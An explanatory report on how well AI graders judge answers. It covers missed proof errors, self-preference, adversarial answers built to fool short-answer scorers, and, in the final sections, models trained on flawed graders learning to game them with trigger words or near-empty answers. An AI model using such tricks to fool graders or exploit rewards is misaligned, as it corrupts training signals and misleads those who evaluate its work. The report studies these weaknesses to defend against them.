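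Pandit and colleagues examined the mistakes of one mid-ranking grader, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, on olympiad problems. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a claim for all inputs but proved it for only one. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split the problem into cases and left one out. The grader accepted both steps. Each sentence was reasonable, but part of the argument was missing. To notice a missing case, a grader has to work out the cases itself.

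The graders ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve very difficult problems, and the researchers suggest that checking solutions may require some of that ability. But the weaker graders were not limited by ability alone. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned at greater length before giving its verdicts, its score for judging steps rose from 61 to 75 on a 100-point scale. (The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a grader cannot do well by accepting everything.) The model was already capable of catching the errors that it found only with longer reasoning. Taking a majority vote over several quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20b brought almost no improvement.

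A grader can also miss an error when its prompt contains all the facts it needs. One test in *SIN-Bench* (2026) gives a model a scientific paper, a question, an answer and a set of passages and figures from the paper, and asks whether that evidence is enough to support the answer. Some of the bad items are easy to spot because their evidence is a random jumble. Others are near misses, in which the evidence is relevant and the conclusion plausible, but a premise is missing or a condition does not match. In a similar near miss, a pupil might say that the tilt causes the seasons and cite a table showing that June is warmer than January. The conclusion is true and the table is relevant, but the table would look the same if the seasons had some other cause.

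Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model all rejected all the easy items. On the near misses, Gemini 3 Pro rejected 25%, GPT-5 rejected 20.8% and the Qwen model rejected 4.4%. A grader that tossed a coin would have rejected half, so the models were strongly inclined to accept, though the paper describes their results as close to chance. The test has only 84 items, and the two larger models' scores match 6 and 5 rejections out of 24, so the exact percentages mean little. The test also measures whether the evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

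Still, all three models looked like perfect graders until the bad items became plausible.

### Stronger writers make errors that are harder to find

Graders do much better on older tests than on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step in solutions from ProcessBench, an earlier test, but only 2.5 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems, and stronger models wrote its solutions, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused the lower score.

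Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied the answering model and the grading model separately. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each of about 4,400 problems 64 times. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The general knowledge and reasoning problems were multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with written working. Each model then graded a sample of the answers from all 15 models, without a reference answer.

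As the problems got harder, the graders rejected a larger share of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught followed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found that the graders tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. When a grader's own solution was wrong, it rejected a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. A grader that cannot solve a problem may therefore miss an error in the working or see one that is not there.

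The strength of the writer had a much larger effect on false acceptances. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker writers, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, one of the stronger ones. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger writers were not failing on a harder set of problems. Nearly all the graders showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

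The researchers attribute this to the kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips. Strong models more often make a mistake early on, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors in the solutions, it found fewer in those written by stronger models.

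An explanation of the seasons can go wrong in the same two ways. A weak answer might say that the tilt brings the northern hemisphere closer to the Sun in June, and then that both hemispheres have summer in June. A stronger wrong answer would say that the northern hemisphere is closer in June and the southern hemisphere is closer in December, which is why Australia has summer at Christmas. That answer is consistent and makes a correct prediction. Only its mechanism is wrong, so a grader that checks whether the parts fit together will find no error.

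A stronger model also makes fewer errors, so a rising false acceptance rate does not mean that the grader accepts more wrong answers in total. Suppose one model is right 50% of the time and another 90% of the time. The grader accepts 90% of correct answers from either model, but it accepts 32% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger model's. Out of 100 answers from the weaker model, it accepts 45 correct and 16 wrong ones, so 74% of the accepted answers are right. Out of 100 from the stronger model, it accepts 81 correct and about 8 wrong ones, so 91% are right. Keeping only the accepted answers therefore raises accuracy by 24 points for the weaker model and by about one point for the stronger model.

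Zhou and colleagues saw this when they used GPT-4o to filter answers to one group of mathematical problems. Before filtering, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter version, but afterward it led by 2.5 points. When the strongest models wrote the answers, filtering helped little, and GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a filter than a model with 7 billion parameters.

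Models that solved more problems also graded more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9 for problems of medium difficulty. For hard mathematical problems, though, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at about 65% as models became more capable, which is a J of 0.3. On hard reasoning questions, the graders did worse than chance, however capable they were.

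All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Zhou and colleagues report that graders that reason at length before answering, and the much larger Qwen3-235B, also had more trouble catching strong writers' errors. The best evidence of a narrower gap comes from Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 accepted at most 14% of the flawed solutions, although some of the strongest models of the time had written them. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier, accepted about 80% of the same solutions.

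The two studies suggest that the grader's strength relative to the writer's matters more than its strength alone. That is a problem for anyone who keeps the same grader for years while the writers improve. Universities face this problem when students use language models, and Corsi and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of British undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. A student who asks a model to tidy up an essay isn't trying to deceive anyone, but if the model improves the prose and leaves a misconception in place, the wrong answer becomes more plausible. The next section covers deliberate attempts to deceive the grader.

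### When the writer and the grader make the same mistake

A pupil who thinks summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun will not correct that mistake in a classmate's answer. Language models can have the same problem because different companies train them on much of the same text, and the problem is worse when one model both writes and grades the answer.

The essay study offers some evidence that models from different companies make similar grading errors. Marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one another more closely than with the human marks, and at least two of the three models put an essay in the same class in over 99% of cases. All three marked the weakest essays too high and the strongest too low, so averaging their marks didn't remove the error. The weighted average was not reliably better than the best single model at any of the three universities.

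Some of this overlap in the models' errors would appear even if the models had nothing in common, because when a human marker gives an essay an unusually harsh mark, all three models will seem too generous. Corsi and colleagues controlled for the human mark when they tested whether the models' errors were correlated, but they had only one human mark per essay and so no independent measure of the essay's quality.

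Hard2Verify has more direct evidence on models that grade their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 was also more likely to accept a correct step if it had written the step itself. These gaps suggest that both models prefer their own output. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps whoever had written them. Gemini also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This is weaker evidence of a preference, because GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find.

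The same doubt applies to the steepest drop in Zhou and colleagues' results. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both come from Alibaba, and the grader may have missed so many of the other model's errors partly because it tends to make the same ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, since graders from other families also caught fewer errors from strong writers. But Zhou and colleagues cite separate work in which grading was especially effective when the writer and the grader came from different families.

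Pandit and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that each of the three models graded a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it. But this is a low bar. A model that accepted all of its own steps would agree with the mathematicians on exactly the share it had got right, so to do better it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

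A reference answer can make up for much of this. GPT-4o seldom accepted its own wrong answers about Korean fire-safety law, but it had the official replies to compare them with, so it did not have to rely on the same knowledge that had produced the errors.

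## How well do graders withstand answers written to fool them?

An adversarial answer is one that a person or a program writes to be accepted, whether or not it is correct. A pupil who explains the seasons by the Earth's distance from the Sun usually believes it, so that answer is wrong but not adversarial. A pupil who has not revised might instead list every astronomy word they remember. Another might add words that the grader seems to reward to a wrong explanation. A more skilled pupil might argue, confidently but wrongly, that the tilt warms the northern hemisphere in June by bringing it closer to the Sun.

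A grader needs no knowledge of astronomy to reject the list of words, because the list contains no claim. It has to ignore the decoration to reject the decorated explanation, and detect that the mechanism is false to reject the well-argued one. Most of the research concerns word lists and decoration, which a program can produce by the thousand.

### Answers with no real content

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, spent years criticising essay-scoring programs for rewarding length and rare words. He complained that one widely used scorer ignored facts, so an essay could say the War of 1812 began in 1945 without losing marks. In 2014 he and students from MIT and Harvard built a program that generated grammatical but meaningless essays from up to three keywords. A commercial scorer gave its essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6.

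Pupils can't take such a program into an exam, but some have fooled automated graders without one. In 2020 an American twelve-year-old was getting poor marks in history on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. He and his mother found that a couple of sentences followed by a list of relevant words earned full marks.

Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) measured this weakness systematically in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*. They trained two typical graders on real students' answers to ten short-answer science and English questions, each worth two or three points. One grader was an older kind of classifier that relies on words, letter sequences and length, and the other was a small neural network. The researchers then generated 25,000 answers that no teacher should accept, including random letters, random words, lists of nouns from the topic, and correct answers with their words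 in random order.

A perfect grader would give all of these answers zero. The older classifier did so for about 77% of them and the neural network for only 53%, although the network agreed better with human markers on real answers. Answers built from the vocabulary of the question fooled the graders more often than answers built from general English. In the best-known result, a grader gave at least one point to up to 60% of the shuffled answers.

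Shuffled answers are more useful for diagnosing graders than for modelling cheating, since only someone who already has a correct answer can shuffle it. A grader that gives marks to shuffled answers makes little use of word order. Willms and Padó tested one such grader.

The results for strings of random letters are harder to excuse. Each grader had one question on which it gave marks to more than 90% of these strings. One string earned full marks because it happened to contain pairs of letters that are common in the words of correct answers. Such letter pairs are a surface feature, a property of the wording that may correlate with correctness but doesn't make an answer correct. Developers include letter sequences so that a pupil who misspells "bamboo" still gets credit, but this also lets random strings earn marks.

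Ding and colleagues tried several countermeasures, mostly on the older classifier. Adding features that describe the grammar of each sentence raised its rejection rate by less than two percentage points. Removing the letter-sequence and single-word features made it reject nearly all of most kinds of fake answer, though it still accepted up to 40% of those built from runs of real words. This change also made it less accurate on real answers, and the researchers warn that such a grader would penalise students who spell badly. Removing the letter-based part of the neural network helped it reject some kinds of fake answer, but most kinds could still fool it.

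The best compromise was to add 1,000 shuffled answers, labelled as wrong, to the classifier's training data. This also helped against other kinds of fake answers, and it reduced accuracy on real answers the least. Ding and colleagues still call the resulting system vulnerable.

They also tried filtering answers before grading and sending the suspicious ones to a teacher. A filter that looked for words missing from a dictionary caught many fakes but also flagged about 3.6% of real answers. If one answer in a hundred were fake, real answers would outnumber fakes by more than three to one among those sent to the teacher. A second filter, which flagged any answer that a simple statistical model of the students' language could not account for, caught more fakes but also flagged over half of the real answers.

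### Wrong answers with altered wording

Students with no special training can also find weaknesses in a grader. For *Fooling it* (2020), Filighera, Steuer and Rensing gave a German university class a week to find answers that a BERT-based grader would misjudge. An earlier paper had reported that a grader of this design agreed with the official marks better than individual human markers did. The students saw only its verdicts. They submitted 619 usable answers and labelled each one themselves. (The researchers excluded one more submission, which was an attempt to run code on their server.)

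The grader accepted 44 of the 328 incorrect answers, or 13.4%. It also accepted 10 of 29 answers that directly contradicted the reference, which brings the false acceptance rate to 15%. Filighera and colleagues regard the 13.4% as a lower limit, because students usually stopped submitting wrong answers once they had found a reliable strategy. The grader also rejected half of the correct answers, so its J on this set was about 0.34. These rates would be different on ordinary homework, because the people in this test were trying to fool the grader.

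One question asked why the root grows first when a seed germinates. The reference answer was that the root can then take up water for the plant, but the grader accepted "The plant needs no water". Six of the 14 students who commented said that the grader rewarded the right words regardless of their order or role in the sentence. Three said that it accepted answers that meant the opposite of the reference.

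The next study replaced the students with a program. In *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022) inserted ordinary adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers from SciEntsBank, the collection of school science answers that Willms and Padó also used. One pupil had written that the root grows because it needs to help the plant stand up. After the program added one adverb, a grader's verdict changed from incorrect to correct. The table shows the effect on two graders, one based on BERT and the other on T5, a language model from Google.

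| Answers graded | Grader | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers to familiar questions | BERT | 83.5% | 73.1% |
| | T5 | 82.7% | 66.3% |
| New questions | BERT | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| | T5 | 75.5% | 54.6% |
| New subjects | BERT | 76.0% | 60.7% |
| | T5 | 72.4% | 55.4% |

The losses run from 10.4 to 20.9 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 22, but the upper end comes from a separate test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. The figures describe a worst case, because an answer counts as lost if any one of the many insertions the program tried changed the verdict. A student who had to choose the words in advance would succeed less often. But there were many ways to alter the vulnerable answers successfully. For new answers to familiar questions, the program found 1,137 successful versions of 26 answers the BERT grader had first judged correctly.

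The cause is again a surface feature. Correct answers in the training data contained 1.1 adjectives on average, and wrong ones contained 0.8. Most of the words that changed verdicts were either much more common in correct answers than in wrong ones or almost absent from the training data.

Human markers did not reliably notice the insertions either. Seven experienced university markers each rated 30 answers, with four markers seeing the original wording and three seeing versions with the insertions. They rated the altered answers as less natural but no more correct, and not significantly more suspicious, though the sample was too small to rule out a slight rise in suspicion. They would have acted on their suspicions in 14 of 120 cases with the original answers and in 5 of 90 with the altered ones. They hardly agreed about what was suspicious, and those who saw the original answers tended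 to suspect ones that were wrong or badly written. Honest students with weak English would therefore be most at risk of being accused.

A more promising defence is to send answers to a person when the grader's confidence is low, as Texas does. The grader's confidence was above 0.8 for most ordinary answers, but only 0.45 to 0.65 for most of the answers whose verdicts the insertions later flipped. It was similarly low for the wrong verdicts after the insertions, so human review would have caught many of them. Filighera and colleagues also recommend limiting how often students can get verdicts from a grader. They are more cautious about training on altered answers, which tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary ones and may not protect against new tricks.

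### Do newer graders fall for the same tricks?

Two studies from January 2026 suggest that language-model graders are much harder to fool with simple tricks. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* tested Qwen2.5-72B as a grader on SciEntsBank by replacing pupils' answers with fixed texts. Some were nearly empty, some contained praise for the answer, and some imitated the format of a grading instruction. The grader rejected over 90% of each type. Its prompt contained the reference answer and a "rubric" that was a set of labels, such as correct, contradictory and irrelevant, rather than a list of criteria.

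One of the replacement answers, a single everyday word, earned full or partial credit in 9.6% of cases. In one of these, the grader praised the pupil for correctly explaining why the solutions in two cups had the same mass, though that explanation had evidently come from the reference answer. Near-empty answers that earn credit are a larger problem when a model is trained on the grader's verdicts.

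The same grader got about 24% of genuine answers wrong when it had only two labels to choose from, so it was more reliable on nonsense than on schoolchildren's genuine answers. Swapping words in genuine answers for supposed synonyms reduced accuracy more than any other alteration in the study. But in one of the two printed examples, the swap turned a sentence about a motor into one about an alarm, so the grader was right to change its verdict.

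*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested padded, hedged and contradictory answers. The researchers took about 3,600 questions from two multiple-choice exams for language models, removed the options, and had GPT-4.1 mini and the small Qwen2.5-7B answer in four ways. Plain answers were three or four sentences long, and padded ones were 10 to 15. Hedged answers were vague and could offer several answers when the model was unsure. Contradictory answers gave the most likely answer near the start and an incompatible one near the end. Four language models compared each answer with the reference, once giving a yes-or-no verdict and once a score from 0 to 1.

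The manipulations mostly lowered scores, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The table shows how often a hedged answer did better than the plain answer to the same graduate-level science question. Each range covers two answering models and two question types.

| Grader | Yes-or-no verdict | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1–4% | 33–49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4–7% | 21–35% |
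| Qwen3-4B | 3–9% | 17–48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0–8% | 13–28% |

Partial credit gives a reason to hedge, just as a pupil may write down two answers in the hope of half marks. But some of the gap between the columns comes from how success is defined. With a yes-or-no verdict, hedging succeeds only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance, while with a score, a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough.

Khatore and colleagues write that plain answers scored higher on average than manipulated ones in every comparison except some with Gemma-2-2B. But in their own results, when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers and the graders gave scores, hedging slightly raised the average in seven of eight comparisons. A lower average also doesn't always mean that a grader detected the manipulation. The manipulated answers were new answers, not rewordings of the plain ones, and the instructions for hedging told the model that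 it did not need to be accurate, so some of the lower scores may be due to less correct answers. The study has no human judgements of which answers were right, so it cannot give a false acceptance rate.

Gemma-2-2B, the smallest grader, accepted far more answers than the other graders, in some conditions all of them, yet hedging seems to succeed no more often against it than against the others. Hedging can succeed only on an answer that the grader would otherwise have marked down, and a grader that accepts nearly everything marks down few answers.

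### Why the old and new results differ

Nobody has run the graders of 2020 and 2026 on the same adversarial answers, so the reasons for the difference are partly guesswork. The biggest change is in the graders. The older ones were trained on a few thousand marked answers and learned to associate certain letter pairs and adjectives with high marks. A general-purpose language model that works from a prompt has no such training set for the question. It can have other biases, but the old tricks do not target them.

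A reference answer probably helps, since a grader can detect that a hedged or empty answer does not match it. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* took its method from earlier work in which a program that gave the same reply to every question did surprisingly well on benchmarks where a language model picks the better of two answers. But a reference is not enough on its own. Filighera and colleagues' graders also compared each answer with one, and a single adverb could still change their verdicts. How much a reference protects a grader depends on how well the grader compares meanings. Khatore and colleagues report success rates only for graders that had a reference, so their results do not show how much of those graders' resistance comes from it.

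The writers' effort also differed. Filighera's students had a week of verdicts to learn from, and the program that inserted adjectives could try thousands of combinations. The 2026 manipulations used one fixed text or instruction for every question and never adjusted to the grader's responses. Both 2026 papers leave stronger attacks that search for a grader's weaknesses to future work. Their results are good evidence that a bluffer who knows nothing about the grader will usually fail against a language model that has a reference, but weak evidence about a persistent writer who can submit answers repeatedly.

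### Wrong answers argued convincingly

Suppose a grader accepts any fluent explanation of the seasons that mentions Earth's tilt. It would reject random letters, a single word, a shuffled answer, a paragraph of self-praise, and an answer that blames the clouds. But it would accept the wrong explanation that summer is warm because the tilt brings the northern hemisphere closer to the Sun. This grader would get a perfect score on a test made up of simple tricks, because they all differ from a correct answer on the surface. The test would not show whether the grader can catch a well-argued error, which has no such surface difference.

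*Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* makes a similar distinction between overt and subtle errors. Its example of an overt error is applying the formula for a square beam to a rectangular one. A subtle error might be using the right formula with the wrong bending axis. The solution then has the same structure as the correct one and differs only in a value that takes expertise to question.

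Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models from five companies write convincing errors and then judge them. In one of their 12 tests, a model is told to write a short, wrong answer to a question, with reasoning that sounds confident, contains at least one mistake, and doesn't hint that anything is wrong. The example in the instructions argues that Venus is the planet closest to the Sun because its thick atmosphere traps the most heat. In a separate prompt, the same model gets the question and the answer and must say yes or no to whether both the answer and the reasoning are incorrect. A yes counts as a success.

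The researchers correct the success rate for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. They take 50% as the chance rate for a yes-or-no question, so the score is (raw rate − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, and a negative score is worse than chance. The table shows seven of the ten models and the average of all ten.

| Model | Own errors flagged | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 1.00 |
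| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | 79% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 0.47 |
| Average of all ten | 90% | 0.79 |

Claude Opus 4.5 failed to flag about a quarter of the errors it had just written on request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged them all, but this ranking is uncertain. The whole study has 3,951 results, or about 33 per model and test. The standard error on the Opus score is 0.20, so its true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

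The test was also easier than real grading. The judging prompt hinted that the answer might be wrong by asking whether it was, and ordinary graders get no such hint. Among the multiple-choice questions, the researchers counted only those the model had first answered correctly, but the results on mathematical proofs suggest that errors are hardest to catch on problems the grader can't solve.

The score measures whether a model agrees with itself, not how often it is right. The expected reply is yes in this test and in the three others that judge explanations, so a model that said yes to everything would score a perfect 1.00. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a habit of agreeing. A "no" could also be the right reply, if the model had failed to write a wrong answer in the first place.

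Two related tests used answers with flawed reasoning but a correct final answer. When the models wrote a correct answer with deliberately wrong reasoning, the average score for recognising this was 0.58, and GPT-5 scored −0.05, or about chance. When they wrote a correct answer with a key step missing from the reasoning, the average was −0.08. That low score may partly reflect how the answers were written, since a model told to leave a gap may not leave a real one. Still, the results are consistent with those of the proof graders that overlooked a missing case. A reference that contains only the final answer would not help graders catch these errors, because the final answer is right.

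Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared each model's self-consistency, averaged over all 12 tests, with how often the model repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed in clinical cases. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for scores on medical exam questions. The link held across models but not across topics within a single model, so it rests on a comparison of ten models and may have another cause. It may arise because a model can apply the same mistaken idea when it writes an answer and when it judges one.

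## What happens when a model is trained on a grader's verdicts?

During training, a language model produces many thousands of answers for the grader to judge. After each batch, the training program changes the model so that answers like the accepted ones become more likely. If the grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, just as it does with correct answers. This can happen without any intention to deceive on the model's part.

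### From verdicts to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning. In each round the model writes several answers to the same question, often four or eight. The grader gives each one a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The program then adjusts the model to make answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

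Suppose a model writes four explanations of the seasons and only one is right. A perfect grader gives the right explanation a 1 and the others a 0. The average is 0.25, so the right explanation is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. If a grader accepts all four or rejects all four, every answer gets the average score and the model learns nothing from the question.

Apart from the grader's verdicts, the program has no information about which answers are correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues work out what this does to the reward. A grader accepts a correct answer with a probability of 1 minus its false rejection rate, and accepts a wrong answer with a probability equal to its false acceptance rate. If a share *p* of the model's answers is correct, the average reward is

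*p* × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − *p*) × false acceptance rate

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

false acceptance rate + J × *p*

because J, Youden's index, is 1 minus the two error rates. In one set of experiments Cai and colleagues took correct verdicts and flipped some of them at random, so that the false acceptance rate was 10% and the false rejection rate 20%. J is then 0.70. A model that is right half the time earns 0.45 on average, and one that is right 60% of the time earns 0.52.

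Subtracting the group average removes the false acceptance rate, which adds the same amount to every answer. This leaves the difference between correct and wrong answers, multiplied by J. With a J of 0.70, a correct answer earns 0.70 more than a wrong one on average, instead of the 1 it would earn with a perfect grader. At a J of 0, both earn the same on average, so the model has nothing to learn from. Below 0, wrong answers earn more, and training makes the model worse.

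With these error rates, the grader judges all four explanations correctly 58% of the time. In 22% of cases it accepts the right explanation and at least one wrong one, which weakens or, very rarely, removes the push towards the right one. In 15% it rejects all four. In the remaining 5% it rejects the right explanation and accepts a wrong one, and the model moves in the wrong direction. Over thousands of questions the useful updates outweigh the harmful ones, so the model still improves, but more slowly.

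### Correcting for random errors

If the grader's two error rates are known, the training program can correct for their effect on the average reward. Cai and colleagues subtract the false acceptance rate from each reward and divide the result by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 20%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0. Standardising the rewards within each group would cancel this correction, because it removes any shift or rescaling, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction in a way that avoids that step.

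Correcting for noisy rewards mattered in some tests. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on mathematics with uncorrected noisy rewards cut its score on an unrelated test of school science from 73.9% to 43.9%. The score stayed at 73.9% with perfect rewards and ended within half a point of that with corrected ones. Random errors in rewards can therefore damage abilities a model already has, as well as slow its learning.

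The method assumes that the error rates are known and do not depend on what the answer contains. When errors do depend on the content, the calculation has an extra term that measures how closely the grader's errors follow the features of an answer that training can increase or decrease. Gupta and Joshi report that one version of the correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes. They found no test of either version on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

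### How good are real graders as a source of reward?

A real grader's J is easy to miscalculate from published error rates. Cai and colleagues report that the language-model grader wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2% of the 500 MATH answers described earlier. Both figures are shares of all 500 answers, but J is calculated from the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of correct answers rejected. Subtracting the published figures from 1 therefore gives a J of 0.50, which is far too high. If half the answers were correct, the two rates would be 67% and 32%, and J would be almost 0. No other split would raise it above 0.04. With an even split, the rule-based checker's J would be about 0.79.

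Cai and colleagues also trained four models on real verdicts of both kinds. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |

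Training with the rule-based checker gave better results for all four models. Training with the language-model grader made the Llama model worse but improved the other three, which a J near 0 does not predict. The language-model grader may have been more accurate on the training questions than on the 500 test answers.

Another possible explanation is that the three models that improved all derive from Alibaba's Qwen, and some Qwen models improve on mathematics tests even when the rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen model's training data included the test, because when given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest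 for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Whatever the cause, a higher score on an old test is weak evidence that the grader was good.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Graders accept some kinds of wrong answer much more often than others, so the errors described in earlier sections are not random.

The grader in the earlier example rejects the 90 wrong explanations of the seasons that blame clouds and accepts the ten that say a hemisphere moves closer to the Sun, so its false acceptance rate is 10%. Each "closer" explanation gets a reward of 1, so training makes them more common and the cloud explanations rarer. Once every wrong explanation is of the "closer" kind, the false acceptance rate is 100%, although the grader has not changed. The right explanation also gets a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't push the model from the wrong explanation to the right one.

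A grader's error rate measured before training applies to the answers the model writes at that point, and training changes those answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how much this matters. They call an error systematic if it depends on something in the question or answer, and random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct.

Their task was arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can mark it perfectly. They built one fault at a time into the checker and trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, on its verdicts. At every step they also recorded the perfect checker's verdicts to measure the model's true accuracy. Each model started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. The table gives the typical results.

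| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower progress, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower progress |
| Accepts numbers close to the right one | Stalls below the level reached with a perfect checker |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls |
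| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost nothing |

Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% for the perfect checker.

The two words had different effects because of what the model wrote with them. It put "Certainly" at the start of its answer and then did the sum much as before. Accuracy stopped improving because every answer now earned 1, so the verdicts no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. With "python", the model began to write something that looked like computer code, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, it gave −33.054. Training had rewarded this faulty method, and the model lost the working method it had used before.

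Egashira and colleagues measured how much better or worse than the group average the answers containing a trigger were before training, according to the perfect checker. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start and tended to appear in worse answers led to collapse. Phrases that tended to appear in better answers led to a stall. Even some that were rare at first did so, because the model picked them up as it learned to answer correctly. Phrases that were rare and tended to appear in worse answers faded away and did no harm.

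### A lower error rate can do more damage

The checker that accepted near misses accepted almost everything by about step 50 of 500. Accuracy still held up, because an answer close to the right number usually comes from mostly correct arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range to cover only numbers above the right answer, or only numbers below it. This checker made fewer false acceptances at the start, but the final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range, unlike a symmetrical one, pushes the model towards answers that are consistently too high or too low.

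Neither the false acceptance rate nor J, measured at the start, would have put these two checkers in the right order.

False rejections that depend on a feature of the answer are less dangerous, because the model can earn a reward only by answering correctly and avoiding that feature. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead inserted repetitive English words that caused the language-detection program to misclassify the text. Both models then improved at arithmetic. But if a checker rejects every answer on a topic, the model cannot earn a reward and learns nothing about that topic.

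Occasional use of a perfect checker can repair some of the damage. Using it for one training step in ten turned most stalls into delays, but preventing a collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger in its answers and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker accepted all of these answers, so it no longer affected training, and the model learned from the perfect one. This remedy needs a perfect checker for at least some questions, and there is usually none for essays and explanations.

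### A training run that ended in near-empty answers

Unlike Egashira and colleagues, who planted their faults, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found one by accident, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader, which received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and replied YES or NO. During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, or pieces of words. The model had stopped answering the questions and wrote only a phrase that announces a solution, which the grader accepted. Gupta and Joshi put the share of answers that had become one such phrase at 94%.

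Zhao and colleagues then tested how common the weakness was. They had a range of graders judge ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and words for "solution" in several languages, to questions from five collections of mathematics and general reasoning. None of these strings answers any of the questions, so every acceptance is an error. The table shows each grader's average false acceptance rate, its highest rate for any one string on any one collection, and, where measured, its agreement with people on ordinary answers.

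| Grader | Average | Highest | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with people almost equally well on ordinary answers, but one accepted empty answers more than four times as often as the other. A test set of only ordinary answers cannot reveal this difference.

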